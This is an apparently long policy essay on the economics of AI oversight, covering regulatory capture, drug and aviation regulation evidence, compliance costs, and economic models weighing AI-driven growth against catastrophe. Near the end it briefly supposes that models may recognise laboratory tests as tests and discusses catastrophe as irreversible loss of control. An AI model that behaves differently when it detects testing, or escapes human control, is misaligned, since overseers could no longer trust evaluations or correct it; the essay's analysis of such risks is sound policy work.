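In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who each know their own circumstances, and that no central authority can collect it. An official deciding whether to delay a model faces a severe form of this problem. Testers can measure whether the model helps with cyberattacks, so she knows something about the danger. But she can barely estimate the benefits she has to weigh against it, because nobody can measure what a million programmers, doctors and teachers would have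 done with the model.

Oversight may also guard against the wrong danger. Koonin, a physicist and former under-secretary at the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that formal safety tests before release are unlikely to work, because a general-purpose model has too many risks and uses and the technology changes too fast. He worries that even simple record-keeping duties could become "compliance theater".

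Amodei reports the same problem at Anthropic. When the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, he writes, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The 95% is surely a figure of speech. People who understand AI safety are scarce, so a pointless requirement can make a company less safe by wasting their time. A bad list would take longer to fix if it were law, because a legislature can't rewrite it in a week as Anthropic can.

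Compliance costs also favour large companies. If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, but less than 0.02% for one that takes in $30 billion. The larger company might therefore welcome the rule. In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The US airline industry is a well-known example. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services.

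Something milder could happen in AI. In *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Dean Ball suggests that official safety standards should start from the developers' own safety frameworks, because nobody else knows enough to write better ones. He may be right, but a newcomer with a different approach to safety would then have to satisfy rules modelled on its competitors' frameworks.

The victims of delay are hard to see. Milton Friedman made this argument about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An official who approves a harmful drug will read about its victims in the newspaper, but most people who die waiting for a good drug never learn that it would have saved them. Officials therefore have a career incentive to be too cautious. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives nuclear power as an example. It argues that overregulation made nuclear power uncompetitive and that hundreds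 of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. The paper doesn't measure this effect, and nuclear plants have become expensive for other reasons too. But if overregulation did cause such deaths, the victims, like Friedman's, mostly wouldn't have known it.

Koonin appears to disagree, because he thinks the people who gain from AI, such as oncologists, farmers and software developers, are so numerous and vocal that no government could restrain its development for long. Both arguments can be right about different benefits, since people will complain if they lose a model they already use, but nobody lobbies for a cure that a delayed model would have found.

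Some critics conclude that governments should only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls this approach "permissionless innovation". Koonin would go further and require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body see them in confidence. He also sees merit in examiners who can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. But he objects to requiring approval before release, and to any pretence that one country's rules can control AI worldwide.

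He doubts that examiners would have much leverage. A bank can't operate without a charter and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its models. I think he underrates how hard moving would be.

According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the standard cluster for frontier work in 2026 has 100,000 chips, costs $3–5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. Publishing the models would be easier, but it would give away what the developer sells. Koonin's argument is stronger for dangers that are no longer new. Ball expects abilities that take a huge amount of computing power today to need much less within 6 to 18 months, and by then many more companies could have them. Oversight of the largest developers would give the public some warning of each new danger but would not contain it permanently.

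### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities. By 1960 the effects were obvious, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

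AI fits this pattern unevenly. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter it within days or switch it off, but if the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around a model may also resist changes to it, even when those changes are technically simple.

One reply to the dilemma is to require transparency first and add binding rules once the dangers are clearer. California more or less did this. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the bill's successor, SB 53, left out SB 1047's annual outside audits, shutdown requirements and large penalties, and kept mainly duties to publish and report. Illinois has since gone further. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's law as a move from disclosure to third-party verification.

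The sequence makes sense, but it is slow. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2028, more than three years after the Californian veto, and developers will have released several generations of models in between. Disclosure may also fail to reveal the information needed for later rules. For example, a transparency law would not have made public the training records that OpenAI searched after the Hugging Face break-in.

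Winter and Bullock propose a second reply, "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later. Governments would collect confidential reports from developers, set up audits, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and write rules that officials can update. Some rules could take effect only if a specified danger appears. The costs would fall mainly on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, because they think even a 5% chance of making the arrival of such an important technology go better would justify the money.

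This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to reverse. It also deals well with Hayek's objection, because officials would spend the early years learning. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to be "sticky", which applies to their proposal too. If an agency has hundreds of staff and dormant powers, the staff may find reasons to use those powers. The agency may also decay. Ball reports that the administration hired an expert who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the government's AI testing centre, then fired him within days, and that the remaining staff spent much of a crisis under a stop-work order.

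### Licensing without a standard

That crisis provided the best example so far of oversight causing lost or delayed benefits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models. Koonin notes that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, but Ball argues that it produced such licensing anyway. The administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

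According to Ball, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission, including the officials who gave it. When they had no standard to apply, the easy answer was no. He lists several costs:

- Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay hurts.
- Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI worldwide, and investors might panic if that stopped being true.
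- Developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do if hardly anyone has it.
- If only a few powerful organisations have the best AI, the public can't see what they do with it.

Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the matter, and he gives no figures for these losses. Still, the episode closely resembles what Winter and Bullock had warned of two months earlier, that an unprepared government might harm industry without helping the public. It also complicates the case against early oversight. A government that does nothing for years may act clumsily when it becomes alarmed, so the benefits lost to careful rules should be compared with those lost to a clumsy reaction.

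### Drugs and medical devices

The best-studied example of regulation delaying benefits is drug approval. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs worked, not just that they were safe. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman used the past size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. Companies introduced about 42 a year before the law and about 16 a year after it, far fewer than he predicted. He estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would have.

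Something other than the American law might have caused the fall, so Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require the same proof. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law halved the productivity of research. That effect is large, though smaller than Peltzman's figures suggest.

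Later evidence shows that reviewers can be faster without being much more careless. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was 56,000 years of life lost. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

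Ariel Stern's 2017 study of medical devices bears most directly on the events of June 2026. The first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about 7 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of the extra wait. Approval became meaningfully faster once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted.

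We can infer little about AI from the size of these effects. Clinical trials take years, while evaluators can test a model in weeks or months. A bad drug also harms mainly the people who take it, while a dangerous model could harm many people who never use it, so the benefit of stopping one could be much larger. The findings about reviewers seem more likely to apply to AI. A frontier AI regulator with few staff and no published standard would probably be slow for the same reasons the FDA was.

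### Apps and websites

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce users' benefits from apps by about a third. The law affected almost all apps at once, so the researchers had no clean comparison group. Their estimate also doesn't count the value of better privacy.

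A study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) also supports the worry about incumbents. It covered the outside companies that supply more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of these effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising suppliers.

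The GDPR burdened people who wrote apps in their spare time. Rules for frontier developers would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, each of which needs a cluster costing billions of dollars to compete, so a few million dollars in compliance costs would rarely determine which companies enter the market. But the apps lost under the GDPR suggest that oversight could also harm small developers. Thousands of small companies build products on frontier models, and a delayed or withdrawn model would hurt them even if they were exempt from every rule.

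### Aviation

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from regulation, since engines, radar and training also improved. But strict safety rules did not prevent flying from growing enormously. Congress helped that growth in 1978 when it began to remove the controls on routes and fares that had kept new airlines out, while leaving the safety rules in place.

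Safety measures can cause deaths if they drive people to something more dangerous. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2007) estimated that the screening of checked baggage after the attacks of September 2001 reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and by 9% at the 50 busiest airports. By their rough calculation, the switch from flying to driving led to more than 100 extra road deaths. Similarly, people who lose access to an AI model with strong safeguards may switch to one with fewer.

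The FAA's certification process would be far too slow for AI. The agency says that certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years. That is tolerable for an airliner that will sell for decades, but a frontier model would be obsolete by then. The FAA manages its workload partly by letting manufacturers' employees do some of the certification. It did this with Boeing's 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator with too few experts would also be tempted to let developers check their own models.

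### What developers would pay

Published estimates of the compliance burden on frontier developers are scarce. One comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. The rule would have required developers of the most advanced models to report every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* gives the bureau's estimate as 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Winter and Bullock describe the same rule as requiring five companies to each send one email every few months. Trade associations told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, the head of a crypto payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

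None of these people is an ideal source, but their disagreement matters little. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour. The table compares that spending with the cost of the reporting rule and with Brundage and colleagues' estimates of audit costs.

| Cost to one developer | Amount | Time Anthropic took to spend as much on computing |
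|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, bureau's estimate, at a lawyer's wage of $100 an hour | $33,000 a year | 1 minute |
| Quarterly reports, Wan's estimate | $570,000–815,500 a year | 17–24 minutes |
| Limited audit (AAL-1) | $300,000–600,000 | 9–17 minutes |
| Audit at the highest levels, if it cost $5 million | $5 million a year | 2½ hours |

These amounts leave out the time of the developer's own researchers, and official estimates of paperwork are often badly wrong. Even if the true costs were ten times higher, Anthropic could easily pay them.

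Delaying a model's release could cost far more than auditing it. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10%. Holding it back for a month would then cost the company about $380 million in revenue, more than 600 times the price of a limited audit. Some customers would buy later, but Ball's point about the short life of a frontier model suggests that much of the revenue would be lost permanently. This estimate also excludes users' losses. A regulator that wants to keep oversight cheap should therefore worry much more about how long its reviews take than about the fees.

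Rules on how people *use* AI can cost far more in total, because so many organisations have to follow them. Koonin considers this kind of regulation feasible and does not object to it, but official estimates put the first-year cost of California's rules on automated decisions at $835 million. *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, quotes a state analysis saying that another bill might cost Californian agencies alone hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

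An often-quoted estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act also concerns particular systems more than frontier developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the estimate, which is that compliance could make up as much as 17% of a system's cost. It was made in 2021 for high-risk systems at companies that did not already follow any of the required practices.

### Would audits speed up adoption?

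Supporters of auditing argue that it could save at least as much as it costs. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to spare each customer the work of investigating a model alone. A hospital that relied on an audited model could also show a court that it had taken reasonable care.

They argue for this without measuring it. The closest evidence comes from simpler products. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that restaurants with an A gained about 5.7% in revenue. So customers respond to a grade they can understand. Some of the gain may have come from other restaurants, though, so it doesn't necessarily show that people ate out more. Jin and Leslie also found fewer cases of food poisoning, but a later reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a drop.

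Businesses are hardly waiting for audits. By the time of Anthropic's filing, nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Most companies evidently consider the existing assurances good enough, or don't think about them much. If audits speed up adoption, the effect is more likely to appear in hospitals, banks and government agencies, where mistakes are serious and someone is held accountable for them.

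### Strict with models, quick with medicines

Amodei wants binding tests for frontier models and faster approval of the medicines they help to find. One objection is that drug regulators have decades of experience of how drugs fail, while nobody has much experience of judging frontier models. If Hayek was right that officials should be more modest where they know less, they should be more hesitant to impose binding tests on models than on medicines.

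Amodei answers that in medicine, slow regulators are a greater danger than lax ones. A better answer starts with who a mistake would harm. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A model that helps someone start an epidemic harms people who never used it, and withdrawing the model would not stop the epidemic. Rules should be strictest where the worst outcome is largest and hardest to undo, so it is consistent to support both faster regulation of medicine and strict oversight of frontier AI. By the same principle, a vaccine designed to spread from person to person should face very strict rules, whether or not AI helped design it.

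His detailed proposals are mostly cautious. He asks agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, or simulated patients in place of some people in a trial's comparison group. Agencies could then adopt these methods as soon as they worked. He wants a similar approach for AI models, with evidence required before permission is given.

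He is less cautious when he calls for "more radical" ways to speed up drug approval and warns regulators against too much scepticism. He justifies this by predicting that AI will produce safer and more effective drugs, but his company would gain from that prediction. He would not let an AI developer skip its tests because of a similar prediction.

He also wants AI to help develop surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, and considers them particularly important for diseases of ageing and the brain. They can save years because researchers don't have to wait for patients to get better or worse. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although the agency's advisers were not convinced it helped patients. Its maker, Biogen, stopped selling it in 2024.

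## How do economic models weigh growth against catastrophe?

A regulator who holds back a powerful model gives up some of its benefits for a lower chance of disaster. Economists have tried to work out when that is a good trade. Their answers range from accepting a one-in-three risk of human extinction to switching AI off at once, and a small change in the assumptions can be enough to turn one answer into the other.

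### How long to run the risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published in 2024, starts with a very simple model. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society that uses advanced AI for *T* years. In each of those years consumption grows at a rate *g*, but there is also a chance *d* that everyone dies. After *T* years:

- consumption per person has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*)
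- the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*dT*)

Survivors then enjoy the higher consumption permanently. Let *u*(*c*) be a person's well-being from a year of consumption *c*, with death counted as zero. Society chooses the *T* that maximizes e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

Suppose it is considering one more year of AI. The expected loss is *d* × *u*(*c*). The gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

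*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*d*

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because common estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the first year of using AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so that year is worth the risk. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, which is more than the gain, and society should never start using AI.

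When to stop depends on how the value of life changes as people get richer. Jones first tries logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 + *gT*. At a risk of 1%, society stops when 6 + 0.1*T* = 10, so *T* is 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times higher, and the chance that anyone is still alive is e^(−0.4), or about 67%.

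Doubling the yearly risk therefore changes the best policy from forty years of AI to none. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and nobody could tell in practice which was right. Under the forty-year policy, well-being would rise from 6 to 10 for survivors, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected well-being is only 6.7. Society would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for an expected gain of 12%.

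### What oversight would have to achieve

Jones doesn't model oversight, but his formula can show how much it would have to reduce the risk. Let *x* = *gT* be the total growth from AI. Expected well-being is then e^(−(*d*/*g*)*x*) × *u*(*c*₀e^*x*), so for any given *x* it depends on the yearly risk *d* and the growth rate *g* only through their ratio. Oversight that cuts the growth rate by 20% therefore raises expected well-being only if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 20%.

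The table applies this to logarithmic utility. In each row, society uses AI for as long as is worthwhile.

| | Growth | Yearly risk | *g*/*d* | Years of AI | Chance of survival | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 10% | 1% | 10 | 40 | 67% | 6.70 |
| Oversight cuts risk by 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 8.9 | 36 | 72% | 6.42 |
| Oversight cuts risk by 20% | 8% | 0.8% | 10 | 50 | 67% | 6.70 |
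| Oversight cuts risk by 30% | 8% | 0.7% | 11.4 | 68 | 62% | 7.11 |

This test is easy to pass for oversight that slows growth only slightly. If audits lowered growth from 10% to 9.9%, they would need to cut the risk by only a little over 1%.

The last row has the highest expected well-being but the lowest chance of survival. When each year of AI use becomes safer, society uses AI for longer and takes more risk in total. A government that wanted oversight to make extinction less likely would also have to limit how long society used AI.

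The 20% rule depends on Jones's simplifying assumption that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, which makes fifty years at 8% growth as good as forty at 10%. People who would rather not wait should demand a larger cut in risk in return for the delay.

The model also leaves out a great deal that matters for oversight:

- One planner decides for everyone, so there are no competing companies or countries.
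- The planner knows the risk from the start and learns nothing along the way.
- Safety research can't lower the risk. Jones points out that if it could, society might do better to delay AI until further research no longer helped.
- A 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk.

### More money or longer lives

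Logarithmic utility is unusual in that well-being rises without limit as consumption grows. Economists often use a parameter, γ, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. With a γ of 2 and Jones's other numbers, *u* is 7 − *c*₀/*c*. Well-being then starts at 6 and can never reach 7, so even limitless wealth would raise it by no more than a sixth.

This makes the planner far more cautious, as Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk show.

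| γ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

Making AI safer can still lead the planner to use it for longer, but only up to a point. With a γ of 2, the optimal total risk under the formula never exceeds about 5.4%, however fast the growth.

Rich and poor people should disagree about the gamble. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, someone with average American consumption would refuse AI altogether. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would want to use AI for about five years. Officials in a rich country may therefore be more cautious than most of the world would like. But the poor would have this reason to gamble only if the growth reached them.

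In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble by adopting AI, and either everyone dies immediately or the benefits begin. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The well-being column, calculated from his formula and numbers, adds up well-being over all future years, with a γ of 2 and less weight on later years. Without AI, the total would be 325.

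| If AI succeeds | Total well-being (γ = 2) | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 2) | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 1.01, nearly logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% | 35% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% | 93% |
| 10% growth, and the death rate halves | 458.0 | 29% | 57% |
| Infinite consumption, and the death rate halves | 466.7 | 30% | 95% |

With a γ of 2, infinite wealth justifies only a slightly larger risk than 10% growth does, but longer lives justify a risk about six times larger. Extra years of life keep their value as people get richer, and years of life are also what extinction would take away.

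So the best argument for accepting a large risk depends on medical cures that are still mostly forecasts. Jones also assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary research would eventually halve it anyway, AI would only make that happen sooner, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. The 90% figure is therefore less convincing to anyone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself.

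### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will build AI and asks how much society should pay to make AI safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person.

What society should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's main case has three assumptions:

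- If society spends nothing, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which comes at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- An amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive. Including a future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

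Jones is unsure of the right inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best share falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective.

One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, thousands of times the likely cost of auditing every frontier developer at the highest level. But Jones had to guess how much spending improves safety, and there may not be enough competent researchers to use that much money.

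Lost output counts as spending too. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States accepted reduced economic activity, worth nearly 4% of GDP, to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. By the same logic, a society could reasonably give up some growth by slowing AI if doing so reduced the risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

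### Learning by waiting

In Jones's models, society already knows how dangerous AI is, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), it has to find out. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage there will continue. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up AI even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

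The longer a new technology goes without causing a disaster, the more confident people become that it is safe. An example in Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and assumes that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. In their model, the best plan is for the sectors where a disaster would do least damage to adopt the technology first, and for the others to follow as confidence grows. A sector that waits loses some output, but it doesn't risk being unable to switch back after a disaster.

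In the example, if disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage is one to five times what they produce. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, adoption should take about 40 years, but it should take almost 60 if the new one improves by 3.8%.

One reason to adopt a better technology more slowly is that the damage grows with the technology's power, since a more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it. In the example, people discount the future by 4% a year, so a permanent harm that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $71 if growth is 2.6% a year and $500 if it is 3.8%.

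The other reason is that when growth is faster, a delay loses a smaller share of the technology's total value. At 2.6% growth, the first ten years account for 13% of the present value of everything the new technology will ever produce, but at 3.8% they account for only 2%, because more of that value lies in the distant future.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The published article limits it to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. In the working paper, faster growth may also justify faster adoption in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to a very rich society as to a poor one, whereas in Jones's more cautious cases it is worth much less. Their argument that delay loses little depends on growth in the distant future being valuable, so it might not hold if extra money were worth much less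 to a richer society.

The argument for gradual adoption is stronger, and it suggests policies a regulator could use. Companies adopt too quickly because others bear much of the damage. Sectors that should wait may also adopt first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could fix both problems, but officials would need to know a lot about each sector. A cruder rule would ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

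Testing a frontier model before release can't do this job on its own, because the same model goes to hospitals, schools and social networks.

### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed no matter how many people use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". But some harms may appear only when people use AI, and society can't learn about those by waiting.

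An invented example with two periods shows how much this matters. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 35% chance that it also does harm of 3 per period. Over the first period alone, full adoption has a slight expected loss (1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05). If everyone adopts AI, any harm becomes known by the end of that period. If half do, the chance of discovering it is 50%, the same as for a laboratory test without any adoption. The table gives the expected total over both periods.

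| First period | If adoption can be undone | If adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts AI | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Half adopt it | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Nobody adopts it, but a laboratory tests it | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nobody ever adopts it | 0 | 0 |

When adoption can be undone, the best policy is to let everyone use AI and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This has a small expected loss in the first period, but there is a 65% chance that AI is harmless and everyone can keep using it. Testing first is best when adoption can't be undone. If there is no useful test, letting half of people adopt AI is still better than forbidding it.

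Gans's argument fits some AI risks much better than others. It works well for a risk such as students becoming lazy, if the model stays on its developer's computers. The developer can withdraw the model, and a laboratory would struggle to predict how students and teachers will adapt over several years. The argument works badly once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw it. It fails completely for extinction, because nobody would survive to use what was learned.

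Laboratory tests of dangerous abilities are therefore worth a lot, though less if models recognise them as tests.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-step policy. The regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either releases the model or withdraws it. The paper argues that a tax on harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

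### A speed limit for a company that knows more

Regulators also know less about the technology than the companies they oversee. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and can never scale it back. Both the company and the regulator learn as the technology grows and as time passes, and the company learns at least as much as the regulator. The company is also too eager to scale up, either because it bears less of the harm than society does or because it captures more of the gains.

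Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend limiting how quickly a company can scale up the technology. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose itself, using only what it knows, and revises it as evidence comes in. The company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes.

It can be proved that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however eager it is. The intuition is that if the company goes slower than the limit, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the hope of learning more, and a reason strong enough to hold back an over-eager company is strong enough for society too. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, society does as well as it would if the regulator were in charge.

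Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. If companies expected officials to abandon a strict rule later, they might ignore it.

This partly answers the objection that regulators know too little to regulate AI. A regulator can protect society without learning the company's secrets. But the regulator's ignorance leaves the public worse off when the technology is good, because a company that knows its technology is safe still has to obey the speed limit. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the company has scaled up. And the model has only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a speed limit would let a more careless rival take the lead.

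### Promising both safety and speed

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not to be confused with Gans), represents a rival indirectly, as a deadline. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of control, below a ceiling each month. It also promises that no advance in AI will arrive more than a year late, because a rival could then overtake. The developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and doing safety research. Nobody knows how productive the safety research will be.

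Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which builds up with every month the model exists, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Going more slowly doesn't reduce the danger of each step, and it gives existing models more months to cause harm. A slowdown therefore makes AI safer only if the developer uses the time for safety research.

His numerical example relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The ceiling on this risk is close to 1% a month, and a steady 1% a month would still add up to a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

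Without new safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to this research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, no policy can meet the ceiling within the permitted delay.

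Gan proposes that the developer first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its original schedule for improving AI. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

This plan needs safety research to be roughly 70% as productive as the example assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all of the service for the first two years and 13% of the service's value over five years. If safety research is as productive as the example assumes, the version of the plan that loses the least value needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start and loses 4.1% of the five-year value.

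These figures rest on judgement, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. A regulator would have to make its promises before finding out. Even the successful plan may not be safe enough. If loss of control meant extinction, an 8% risk would be more than Jones would accept in exchange for infinite wealth with a γ of 2, though far less than he would accept in exchange for a halved death rate.

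### What a year's delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also published work in 2026 on when to build advanced AI. Drawing on this and earlier work, Gan tests whether another month's delay is worthwhile by comparing the safety gained with the extra exposure to danger. In one of Bostrom's models, a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one.

Delay has another cost, because people go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. Jones's death rates allow a rough estimate for people alive today. If 1% of people die each year regardless of age, a person can expect to live another 100 years. If AI halves the death rate, that becomes 200. (The figure of 100 is obviously too high for most people, because real death rates rise with age.)

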